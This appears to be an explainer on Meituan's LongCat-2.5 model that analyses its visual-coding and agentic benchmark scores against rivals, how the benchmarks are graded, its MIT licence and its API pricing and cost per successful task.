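The model also gets the site's images, icons and fonts, and it must supply a script that starts the finished site. Two other AI models then grade the result. One compares each page with its picture, block by block, to produce the visual score. The other operates the site like a user and follows a prepared list of checks, each with an aim, the actions to take and the expected result. For a shop, a check might be to change an item's quantity to two and confirm that the total doubles. The functional score is the percentage of checks that pass.

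He and colleagues compared both graders with people. The model that operates the sites gave the same verdict as human annotators on 218 of 250 checks, or 87%. If it is as likely to fail a working feature as to pass a broken one, a site that works perfectly would score only about 87. The visual judge's rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with human rankings, compared with 0.78 between human annotators. Four visual judges gave different scores but put four tested models in the same order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact scores.

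The published results are for models from late 2025, several generations behind LongCat-2.5's rivals. They are still useful because they show visual and coding skill coming apart. These are scores out of 100 in a harness called OpenHands:

| Model | Static page, desktop | Static page, phone | Interactive, visual / functional | Full-stack, visual / functional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.9 | 47.7 | 46.5 / 66.7 | 38.4 / 57.6 |
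| GPT-5 | 49.0 | 40.5 | 23.9 / 61.4 | 18.3 / 49.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 63.3 | 48.3 | 29.7 / 40.7 | 11.7 / 22.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at copying a single page but fell far behind on complete websites. GPT-5's interactive sites worked nearly as well as Claude's but looked much less like the pictures. All three models did worse on phone layouts than on desktop ones.

He and colleagues also describe typical failures. On static pages, the models misaligned elements, got sizes and colours wrong, and often chose images by filename rather than content. On larger sites, the home page was usually decent, but later pages got worse. Even strong models tended to build for normal use and leave out the exceptions. In an online shop, for example, the checkout might not handle an expired card.

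Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5 leads on Vision2Web in Meituan's comparison. That ranking is more informative than a score alone, because Vision2Web scores depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 35.2 on interactive front ends in OpenHands but 14.0 in Claude Code. *WebCoder* (2026), a paper on training models for front-end work, covers only the 66 interactive tasks and uses Zhipu's GLM-4.6V as the visual judge, where He and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, so its scores can't be compared with theirs.

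### 3DCodeBench: building objects in code

3DCodeBench comes from Google and the University of Southern California and covers 212 kinds of object, from crabs to bathroom sinks. The model gets either a text description or pictures of the object from up to four angles. It has to write a Python script that builds the object in Blender, a free 3D modelling program. The median reference script has 387 lines.

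Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeBench*, grade the results in several ways. They first check whether the script runs and produces a shape at all. They then render the shape from four angles and use image-recognition networks, including one called SigLIP-2, to measure how similar the views are to those of the reference object. Another network, Uni3D, compares the two 3D shapes directly. A fourth measure, the Chamfer distance, works on points taken from the two surfaces A and B. In its usual form it is:

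CD(A, B) = average distance from each point in A to the nearest point in B + average distance from each point in B to the nearest point in A

A low distance doesn't guarantee a sound object. If a chair's leg hangs a centimetre below the seat, nearly every point is still on or very near the reference surface, so the distance is close to zero. Gao and colleagues found that such floating and disconnected parts were among the most common faults in scripts that ran.

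They also collected about 3,100 human votes comparing pairs of objects. Across 12 models, average SigLIP-2 similarity had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. That is good evidence that the measure can rank models, but much weaker evidence that it can judge a single object, since a model's average can be high even if some of its chairs fall apart.

快科技 (2026) reports in *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* that LongCat-2.5 scored 55.4 on the text-to-3D part, slightly ahead of its rivals. The article doesn't name the measure. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, one of the rivals 快科技 lists, on the same part. On the first try, 88% of its scripts ran, and it scored 0.186 for SigLIP-2 similarity and 0.526 for Uni3D similarity. Only the Uni3D score, multiplied by 100, is slightly below 55.4, so Meituan probably reports Uni3D similarity, unless it combined several measures or used a different set-up.

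If so, it also matters how Meituan counted scripts that failed to run. Gao and colleagues report each measure both ways, averaging only successful scripts and then counting every failure as zero. Leaving out failures can inflate the score of a model that fails on the hard objects. Of the models they tested on text-to-3D, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest Uni3D similarity for successful scripts, 0.574, but only 45% of its scripts ran. Counting failures as zero lowers its score to about 0.26, compared with about 0.46 for GPT-5.5.

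### What the split suggests

LongCat-2.5's known score on 3DCodeBench is for the part in which the model reads a description and writes a script. This takes spatial reasoning, such as working out where a crab's legs join its body, but it doesn't test vision. The image-to-3D part would be a better test of that, and Vision2Web is better still because every task starts from pictures. LongCat-2.5's lead on 3DCodeBench is also small.

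The two benchmarks also differ in scale. A 3D object is one script with one result, while a website has many files and pages that must work together. Claude Opus 5 could be ahead on Vision2Web because it reads screens more accurately or because it is better at keeping a large project consistent. Separate visual and functional scores for each level would help show which. Vision2Web is more relevant to work like the checkout repair, so Claude Opus 5 is the safer choice for that work, based on Meituan's own figures.

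Some evidence also bears on the last step of the checkout example, the check in the browser. When Gao and colleagues gave models the error message from a failed script and up to two more attempts, the share of scripts that ran rose from about 70% to 97%. They then let models work freely as agents in harnesses such as Claude Code, and nearly all the scripts ran. But on objects that a model had managed both with and without the harness, the shapes were no more accurate. Models can use error messages to find the fault and often the exact line, but to notice a floating leg they have to look at the picture and judge it. The comparison is not quite fair to the agents, because they could stop as soon as Blender produced a shape.

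In *VoxelCodeBench*, Zheng and Bordes (2026) found the same gap in a different program. They asked models to build things out of small cubes in Unreal Engine, software for making video games. The models were far better at writing code that ran than at putting the cubes in the right places, especially in scenes with several objects.

### A trial by 智东西

智东西 tried LongCat-2.5 on launch day. The model's drawing of a pelican on a bicycle was largely complete, detailed and consistent in style, but the pelican's scarf was slightly crooked. The reporters then asked the model to analyze Amazon's third-quarter results in slides with charts. They liked the structure of the analysis and the mix of charts and risk warnings, and they found no wrong numbers in a first check against the results. Some slides were too crowded, some text was too small, and a few conclusions were too definite.

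Overall, 智东西 found the model fast and its web pages attractive, but said it could improve on fine detail and on how it positions and overlaps objects. Trouble with overlap is relevant to the checkout page, where one element covers another. But two tasks are very little evidence, and neither required the model to find a fault in an image. The pelican is also a popular informal test of language models, so LongCat-2.5 may have seen many examples of it in training.

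### Meituan's demonstrations

Meituan's own examples are more ambitious. One is a web page that simulates fluid, where clicking or dragging the mouse makes ink swirl across the screen. Another shows a 3D model of the bronze sacred tree from Sanxingdui, an archaeological site in south-western China. Users can rotate the model, zoom in, double-click to focus on a part and open an information panel. 智东西 also describes a miniature carousel, a model city and a page about traditional Chinese colours.

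The event page comes closest to testing vision and coding together. The user uploads a photo of a venue and describes the event in ordinary language, and LongCat-2.5 makes an invitation page where guests can sign up and the organiser can view the list and export it as a table. This requires working code and some understanding of the photo. But many different pages would suit the same venue, so success is less clear-cut than whether a checkout button is covered.

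Franzen reports that Meituan has also highlighted work by outside developers, including a website for a car launch, a fantasy game interface and a site for managing a shop. He considers such examples good leads for prototypes and internal tools, but says a real shop's code still has to pass the usual checks on function, accessibility and maintenance.

None of this gives a success rate, because that also requires the number of failed attempts. A model that succeeds at a task only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a model that succeeds 80% of the time is almost certain to. If a company shows only the best of ten attempts, a good demonstration is therefore nearly as likely from the weak model as from the strong one. It does show that the model can do the task, provided nobody corrected the code by hand.

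Meituan released the weights on 9 November, which made independent testing easier, but news coverage since then doesn't appear to include any test of visual coding. 杨, for example, repeats Meituan's claim of a significant improvement in visual coding without testing it. Teams considering the model will have to run their own tests.

### A test with a known answer

Franzen proposes starting with a visual regression, a fault in the look of a page that used to be right, for which the team already has a fix. The agent gets the screenshot, a test copy of the project and a way to render the patched page. The team then checks four things:

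| Check | How to do it | A failure that looks fine in a screenshot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Compare the patch with the known fix, and look at other pages that use the same component | The agent moves the button on this page, and the overlap remains on the gift-card page |
| Size of the change | Count the files and lines changed | The agent rewrites the whole checkout to fix one style rule |
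| Keyboard navigation | Go through the page with the Tab key and press Enter on the button | The agent replaces the button with a clickable box that the keyboard can't reach |
| Screen sizes | Render the page at phone, tablet and desktop widths | The phone layout is right, but the desktop layout now has a gap |

A patch can be correct and still differ from the known fix, so someone has to read each patch. The team should also delete the project's Git history from the test copy, as Meituan does in training. Faults from a private project are best, since a public project could be in the training data.

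Two extra runs would show how much the model's visual judgment contributes. In the first, the agent gets a written description of the fault instead of the screenshot. If it succeeds with the description and fails with the screenshot, it can write the repair but has trouble finding the fault in an image. In the second, the agent gets a screenshot of a page with no faults and should leave the code unchanged.

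A test should include more than one fault, because the result can change from one attempt to the next. With 20 faults and 14 good repairs, the measured repair rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. That is precise enough to decide whether LongCat-2.5 is worth using for routine repairs. Ranking it against a model of similar ability would take many more faults, with both models tested on the same ones in the same harness.

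## How does it score against its predecessor and its rivals?

Meituan compared LongCat-2.5 with other models on nine benchmarks of coding, general agent work and visual agent work. 快科技 lists the rivals as Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Franzen also gives results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and LongCat-2.0. Apart from the two visual coding benchmarks, Vision2Web and 3DCodeBench, they are:

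- Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands in a terminal
- DeepSWE 1.1, which tests repairs to existing software projects
- the question-answering part of SWE Atlas, with questions about how a codebase works
- AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can automate tasks
- BrowseComp, which asks for facts that usually take many web searches to find
- LongCatClawBench, a test of general agent tasks that is evidently Meituan's own

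These are the scores out of 100 that Meituan reported, with a dash where the launch coverage gives no figure:

| Benchmark | LongCat-2.5 | LongCat-2.0 | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.4 | 70.8 | within 1 point |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.5 | – | 53.9 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 64.6 | 9.7 | – |
| SWE Atlas, question answering | 58.3 | 33.1 | – |
| AutomationBench | 51.8 | – | 50.3 |
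| BrowseComp | 91.9 | 79.9 | lower |

LongCat-2.5 also came first on LongCatClawBench, according to 快科技 and 智东西, but neither gives its score.

### The leap on DeepSWE

LongCat-2.5 is the same size as LongCat-2.0 but did much better on all four benchmarks where both models have scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it failed about 10 of the 89 tasks, while the older model failed 26. Franzen suggests that teams who ruled out LongCat-2.0 for work on their code should test the new model.

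The jump from 9.7 to 64.6 on DeepSWE is much larger than the other gains. The 9.7 is strangely low, because LongCat-2.0 was good at coding. It scored 59.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of repairs to real projects, according to its model card. Its 70.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro (70.7) and Claude Opus 4.7 (71.7).

Part of the explanation may be that long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a repair takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that makes a mistake in 4.6% of steps will complete 9.7% of repairs. A model that makes one in 0.9% of steps will complete 64.6%. By the same formula, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores imply that LongCat-2.5 makes mistakes about 2.8 times less often than LongCat-2.0. An equal improvement on DeepSWE would have raised the score to about 43, which is more than half of the actual gain. (This is only a rough guide,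 since real agents can notice a mistake and undo it.)

The harness could account for much of the rest. If it rejected the format of LongCat-2.0's edits, the model would have failed almost every task, and the mixed-harness training that IT之家 reports for LongCat-2.5 could have fixed those failures all at once. People who use a similar harness would benefit as much as if the model had become better at programming, but those whose harness already worked well with LongCat-2.0 should see a smaller gain.

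Meituan's training tasks may also resemble the benchmark. Meituan made many of them from public GitHub pull requests, and if DeepSWE uses public projects too, LongCat-2.5 may have trained on the same code or even the same bugs. The launch coverage doesn't mention a check for such overlap.

The score of 64.6 is plausible in itself, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher in Meituan's comparison. The best way to explain the 9.7 is to read the records of LongCat-2.0's failed attempts. If most of them ended in rejected edits or ran out of time, the improvement mainly reflects better handling of the harness. Meituan has published the weights of both models, so an outside team with enough hardware could run this check.

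### Two versions of Terminal-Bench

LongCat-2.5 nearly ties with Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trails it by 15 points on version 4.0. The gap is smaller on 2.1 mainly because that version has become too easy to separate strong models.

Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and tests that check the result, according to *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026), which introduced version 2.0. The best models scored below 65% on that version at the time. Version 2.1 corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had relied on outside software that later changed, some allowed too little time or memory, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. No task in version 2.1 remains unsolved, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, though different models may have solved different tasks.

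A model that scores 88.4 can improve by only about ten tasks, and a one-point difference represents less than one task.

The Terminal-Bench team built version 3.0 because scores on the old tasks had bunched together. In its tests of several models on versions 2.1 and 3.0, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 83.8% to 33.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.9% to 21.1%, so the gap between them grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Grok 4.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 (79.3%) but lower on 3.0 (17.8%).

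Comparing the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) gives a rough idea of how much the easier tasks shrink a gap. On version 4.0, the odds are 53.9/46.1 ≈ 1.17 for Opus 5 and 38.5/61.5 ≈ 0.63 for LongCat-2.5, so Opus 5's are about 1.87 times as high. On version 2.1, LongCat-2.5's odds are 88.4/11.6 ≈ 7.6. If the same ratio held there, Opus 5 would have odds of about 14.2 and a score of 93.4, so the easier tasks alone would shrink its lead from 15 points to 5.

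The actual difference was no more than one point, so something else must account for the other four or so. The same calculation for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 predicts a gap of 8.8 points on version 2.1, which is also about four points too high, so the extra narrowing isn't unique to LongCat-2.5. A model's last few failures on an old benchmark may be due more to refusals or an overly strict test than to its ability.

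The newer versions also cover more kinds of work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, version 4.0 has 66 tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Some need several connected machines or a graphics processor. Meituan's training on pull requests would help less with designing hardware than with fixing a faulty program.

LongCat-2.5 could also have seen some of the older tasks in training, since they had been public for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores count against this as the main explanation. LongCat-2.5 was within a point of Sol on version 2.1 and slightly ahead on version 4.0. If it had memorised many of the old tasks, it should have fallen behind Sol on the new ones.

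### Searching the web and automating work

Meituan's scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. According to its technical report, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 scored 73.1 in January 2026. LongCat-2.0 scored 79.9 in June, and LongCat-2.5 scored 91.9 in November. Some of this may come from better search tools or from allowing more searches, because the score depends on both the model and its harness. An agent with web access can also sometimes find a published answer to a benchmark question instead of working it out. Still, a gain of 12 points in about four months suggests a real improvement in search.

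LongCat-2.5 leads Opus 5 by only 1.5 points on AutomationBench. If every task is pass or fail and the two models' results are independent, each model would have to attempt about 8,500 tasks for that gap to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Testing both on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but it is safer to call this result a tie.

LongCatClawBench deserves less weight than the other benchmarks because Meituan designed it and has an interest in the result. Meituan chose the tasks and the grading, and a company is likely to choose the kind of work it is training its model to do. Its rivals have had no chance to prepare for the test. The "Claw" in the name suggests a link with OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses to which Meituan adapted the preview. If so, the benchmark could be useful to people who run LongCat-2.5 in OpenClaw, but it is a poor basis for ranking models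 in general.

### Is it between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5?

Meituan's summary is that LongCat-2.5 scores between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several mainstream benchmarks and above Opus 5 on some, 秦 reports. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows the best check, because its public leaderboard has scores for both Claude models. The table below adds Meituan's result to a selection from the October leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*:

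| Model | Released (2026) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 64.8 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 58.2 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 58.2 ± 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 53.9 ± 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 44.5 ± 3.8 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 14 August | 41.8 ± 3.2 |
| LongCat-2.5 (open weights) | 2 November | 38.5 (Meituan's figure) |
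| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 37.3 ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 23.6 ± 3.6 |

The margins reflect how much scores vary from run to run. They don't cover the uncertainty from using these 66 tasks rather than others.

LongCat-2.5 scores almost exactly halfway between the two Claude models, so the summary is accurate for this test. But those two models are 30 points apart, and seven other models on the leaderboard also fall between them. One is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released nearly five months before LongCat-2.5 and which probably still scores higher.

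The summary partly understates LongCat-2.5's results on the other benchmarks. LongCat-2.5 came first on four of the nine: AutomationBench, BrowseComp, LongCatClawBench and 3DCodeBench. Opus 5 was ahead on Vision2Web and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the two were level on Terminal-Bench 2.1. 快科技 also describes LongCat-2.5 as somewhat behind the leading foreign models on code and terminal tasks. "Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5" therefore fairly describes its terminal work, and probably its coding. By Meituan's figures, it is level with Opus 5 or slightly ahead on web search and automation.

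### Who ran the tests, and how

Franzen notes that Meituan combined scores from its own runs with published ones. It did the same for LongCat-2.0, whose model card marks scores from elsewhere with an asterisk. In that card, every rival's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score has an asterisk, so Meituan had tested only its own model on that benchmark.

The Opus 5 score of 53.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 evidently came from the leaderboard too, because the leaderboard lists exactly the same figure. LongCat-2.5's 38.5 must be Meituan's own measurement, as the October leaderboard predates the model. It matches 127 successes in 330 attempts, or five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. The leaderboard scores also fit five attempts per task, so Meituan probably used the standard number of attempts.

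LongCat-2.5 may have run in a different harness from the models on the leaderboard. The launch coverage doesn't name its harness, while the leaderboard's Claude models ran in Claude Code and its GPT models in OpenAI's Codex. A company's own coding tool probably suits its models well, and many customers use the two together, but this makes it harder to compare the models alone. The leaderboard's GLM-5.3 run also used Claude Code. Meituan adapted LongCat-2.5 to that harness, so running LongCat-2.5 in it would give a much cleaner comparison between the two open-weight models.

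Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts, can matter even more. On the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort and 58 at its highest. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings differed by 20 points. Comparing one model at full effort with another at medium effort could easily put them in the wrong order.

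The leaderboard result for Opus 5 used the "xhigh" setting, but the model also has a "max" setting. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, Opus 5 scored 36.9 at "high" and 44.3 at "max". Its 15-point lead over LongCat-2.5 may therefore be larger at "max".

The exact version of a benchmark matters too. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1% when Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected tasks from version 2.0, according to its release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026). For version 4.0, the developers fixed 19 tasks from 3.0, removed eight and gave agents eight hours for each task. They say in the release note that such changes require fresh runs. Opus 5 scored 42.7 on version 3.0, 11 points below its result on 4.0, so comparing that older score with LongCat-2.5's 38.5 would make the two models look much closer than they are.

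### The newer models Meituan left out

Meituan compared LongCat-2.5 with the predecessors of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic announced Opus 5.5 on 22 September and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, five to six weeks before LongCat-2.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, LongCat-2.5 scores about 26 points below Opus 5.5 and 20 below GPT-6.1 Sol.

Franzen interprets the choice as a case for a model just below the frontier that can compete with the previous generation of premium models on selected tasks at a much lower price. Meituan mentions only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in its summary, which fits that reading.

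Some of the omissions may have an innocent explanation, since running a new model on nine benchmarks takes time and money, and Meituan may have settled its comparison before late September. But Meituan was willing to use published scores, and the October leaderboard already had results for both new models, so adding them to the Terminal-Bench 4.0 comparison would have taken very little work.

GPT-6 Astra had been out even longer, since 3 September. Leaving out all three makes LongCat-2.5 look closer to the best models than it was at release.

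### The strongest open-weight rivals

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 41.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any open-weight model on the October leaderboard. LongCat-2.5 scored 3.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this benchmark, Meituan therefore roughly matched an open-weight model that Zhipu had released eleven weeks earlier, in August. The related GLM-5.3-Flash scored 35.8.

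DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the obvious alternative for code repairs because it scores higher than LongCat-2.5 on DeepSWE, but it still trails the best closed models. Artificial Analysis also ran it on FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the AI company Cognition with 132 tasks in real open-source projects. A solution counts only if the project's maintainers would accept it, and the tasks are private, so no model can have seen them in training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 28%, the most of any open-weight model, while Opus 5.5 solved 46%. LongCat-2.5's DeepSWE score may likewise overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar projects.

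Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro could be a stronger rival than either. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's runs, the highest of all, but Moonshot had not released the model's weights by 27 October. LongCat-2.5 would be far behind if that result carried over to Meituan's test conditions.

### Independent rankings and the frontier

Artificial Analysis published version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, six days before Meituan introduced LongCat-2.5. These scores show the field the model entered:

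| Model | Intelligence Index v5 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights not yet released) | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 32 |

LongCat-2.5 does about as well as GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If it did so across the whole index, it would score around 30. That would be among the best scores for models with released weights, but well behind the leaders and below Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's current range.

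This estimate is weak because Meituan's launch comparison covers so little of the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of it, and a version of AutomationBench another 5%. The rest includes scientific research, advanced physics and factual knowledge, with a penalty for made-up answers. LongCat-2.5 could be much better or worse at these than its agent scores suggest. Even on automation, its narrow lead over Opus 5 may not put it near the top, as Gemini 4 Argon scored 78% on Artificial Analysis's version. (That version may differ too much from Meituan's to compare the two scores directly.)

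The new index also gives reason to be cautious about public benchmarks. In the previous version, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open. In version 5, it is 12 points behind. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of the index on private tests or tests with hidden answers, where models are less likely to benefit from having seen the questions. But it also changed the subjects, and Kimi is especially weak on the new science tasks, so leaked questions may not be the main cause of the wider gap. Still, Meituan's strongest results for LongCat-2.5 are on public tests such as BrowseComp and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and a run on FrontierCode 2.0 would help show how much of the model's coding ability carries over to tasks it can't have seen.

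## What does the MIT License allow, and what does the model cost to use?

Anyone may download LongCat-2.5 and use it commercially without paying Meituan, but the weights need more memory than most companies have in a single machine. Most people will therefore use the model through Meituan's API and pay by the token.

### What the licence covers

The MIT License lets anyone who has a copy of the software use, copy, modify, publish, sublicense and sell it. The only condition is that every copy, or substantial part of one, must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence also excludes any warranty, so if a patch written by LongCat-2.5 brings down an online shop, it gives the owner no claim against Meituan. Meituan's announcement, carried by the business news outlet Yicai (2026) in *美团LongCat-2.5开源*, specifically allows commercial deployment and further training without extra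 permission.

A software company can train LongCat-2.5 further on its own code, sell the result and keep the new weights secret. It has to include Meituan's notice if it gives customers a copy, but not if they only send requests over the internet, because then they never receive one.

The licence also places no limits on how people use the model's output. A company can have LongCat-2.5 write a million worked examples and train a smaller model on them, which is a form of distillation. The smaller model contains none of Meituan's weights, so it probably doesn't need the licence notice. The terms of closed models commonly forbid using their output to build a competitor. The MIT License covers only the downloaded files, so someone who distills through Meituan's API should also read that service's terms.

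According to the LongCat-2.0 model card, the licence grants no rights to Meituan's trademarks or patents. A company can sell a modified LongCat, but it shouldn't use the name in a way that suggests Meituan made it. The MIT License doesn't mention patents, and some lawyers think that permission to use and sell software implies permission to use the patents it depends on. Meituan seems to reject that reading, but it also states in the card that nothing there restricts the MIT License. A business that wants certainty about patents would be better off with the Apache License 2.0, another common permissive licence, which grants patent rights explicitly.

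It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, since an automatic process produces them and many countries require a human author for copyright. If it doesn't, Meituan may be unable to enforce the notice condition, but people can still use the model.

### Licences that are almost MIT

Some of Meituan's rivals add a condition to the MIT License. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* lists the licence for that model, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, as "Modified MIT". MiniMax's added condition also concerns displaying the model's name in commercial products.

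Moonshot's condition would not affect most small companies, but a large retailer that used Moonshot's model in its app would have to advertise Moonshot to its customers. If the retailer used LongCat-2.5 instead, it would only have to keep the license text with each copy of the weights.

Meta's Llama licences are much more restrictive. They forbid certain uses, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out need separate permission from Meta. But DeepSeek released R1 under the plain MIT License in January 2025 and expressly invited people to distill it. Meituan's terms are therefore as generous as any among large open-weight models, though not unusually so.

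### Are weights without data open source?

The traditional definition of open source requires releasing a program's source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it. People disagree about what the equivalent is for a language model.

On one view, Meituan has published the form of the model that people use to make changes, which is the weights. A developer who wants LongCat-2.5 to write better Japanese would train the existing weights a little further. Hardly anyone would repeat the pretraining, even with all the data, since it took more than 35 trillion tokens for LongCat-2.0.

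The opposing answer is that weights are more like a compiled program, which people can run and patch but can't read. Further training can change the model's behavior without revealing why it behaved as it did. Outsiders also can't search the training data for benchmark answers. They can do this for the OLMo models, because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes their data and training code.

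The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the traditional definition of open source, published a separate one for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some free-software advocates criticised it as too lenient because it doesn't require the data itself. LongCat-2.5 doesn't meet even this standard, since Meituan has apparently published neither its training code nor that much detail about its data. "Open weights" is the accurate term, although the difference matters little to a company that only wants to run or adapt the model.

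### Meituan's prices

Meituan charges $0.30 per million uncached input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for LongCat-2.5. Franzen describes these limited-time rates as discounted.

The regular prices are probably about two and a half times the discounted ones. LongCat-2.0 has the same discounted prices, which OpenRouter's *Meituan* listing shows as 60% off. That implies regular prices of $0.75 for input and $3.00 for output, and modelcompare.dev's *longcat* (2026) listed almost exactly those prices for LongCat-2.0 in early July. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 API Platform Quick Start* shows the same discount in yuan, from 5 to 2 for input and from 20 to 8 for output. Meituan could still set a different regular price for LongCat-2.5.

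Cached input is much cheaper than uncached input. An agent resends its whole record to the model at every step, so most of each request repeats the last one, and the service can reuse the keys and values it has already calculated. For LongCat-2.0, OpenRouter lists a cached rate of $0.006 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the uncached rate. Tabbit lists a matching price in yuan but also says that cached tokens are free. In the example below, the difference is about one cent.

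Suppose a coding agent takes 40 steps and its record grows steadily from 10,000 to 90,000 tokens. The average request is 50,000 tokens long, so the model reads 2 million tokens in total. If it also writes 50,000 tokens, the task costs:

(2 × $0.30) + (0.05 × $1.20) = $0.66

This treats every input token as new, although only about 90,000 of them are. In practice, caches expire and harnesses sometimes rewrite earlier parts of the record, so not every repeated token is read from the cache. Tabbit's *OpenRouter Channel Data* (2026) reports that 88.9% of LongCat-2.0's input tokens on OpenRouter came from the cache, which lowered the average input price to about $0.039 per million. At that price, the task costs 14 cents, nearly half of it for output.

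The table compares this with other models. The closed models' prices come from the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*). The Kimi price comes from Doubleword, which runs open-weight models for customers. LongCat-2.5's cached rates and regular prices are inferred from LongCat-2.0's.

| Model | Input / cached / output, per million tokens | Task, nothing cached | Task, 88.9% cached |
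| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-2.5, discounted | $0.30 / $0.006 / $1.20 | $0.66 | $0.14 |
| LongCat-2.5, regular | $0.75 / $0.015 / $3.00 | $1.65 | $0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Doubleword | $0.66 / $0.13 / $3.41 | $1.49 | $0.55 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 / $40 | $18.00 | $4.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September price | $10 / $1 / $50 | $22.50 | $6.50 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the same input and output prices as GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are among the most expensive models, and the price gap between LongCat-2.5 and a smaller closed model would be narrower. Kimi K2.6 is also older than the Kimi K3.1 Pro that Artificial Analysis tested in October. Doubleword halves its price for customers who can wait up to 24 hours, but the discount is of little use for an agent, which needs each answer before it can take the next step.

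The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. Reasoning counts as output, so a model that generates long reasoning can cost more than its price per token suggests. Techkoll, citing The Decoder, reports that users can switch off LongCat-2.5's reasoning and that its answers can run to 128,000 tokens. An answer of that length would cost 15 cents at the discounted rate.

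Images add very little. If a screenshot takes 1,500 tokens, as it would with LongCat-Next's tokenizer, a thousand screenshots cost 45 cents.

### When a cheap attempt is not a cheap success

A failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. Someone or something also has to check each attempt, at a cost of h, so the average cost of a success is:

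(c + h) / p

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, LongCat-2.5 succeeded in 38.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 58.2%, so LongCat-2.5 needs about 2.6 attempts per success and GPT-6 Astra about 1.7. With the cached prices above, the cost of a success depends heavily on the checking:

| Cost of checking one attempt | LongCat-2.5, per success | GPT-6 Astra, per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0.36 | $11.17 |
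| $5 | $13 | $20 |
| $12.30 | $32 | $32 |
| $30 | $78 | $63 |

LongCat-2.5 is about 30 times cheaper if automatic tests can check the work for free. Its cost advantage disappears once checking costs about $12, or ten minutes of an engineer's time at $75 an hour. Reading a patch to a large project can easily take longer. Without caching, the break-even point would be about $42, because uncached input adds more to the cost of the more expensive model.

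The formula also makes the weaker model look better than it is. An average of 38.5% doesn't mean that every task has a 38.5% chance of being solved. LongCat-2.5 may solve some tasks every time and never solve others, and retrying the ones it can't solve wastes money.

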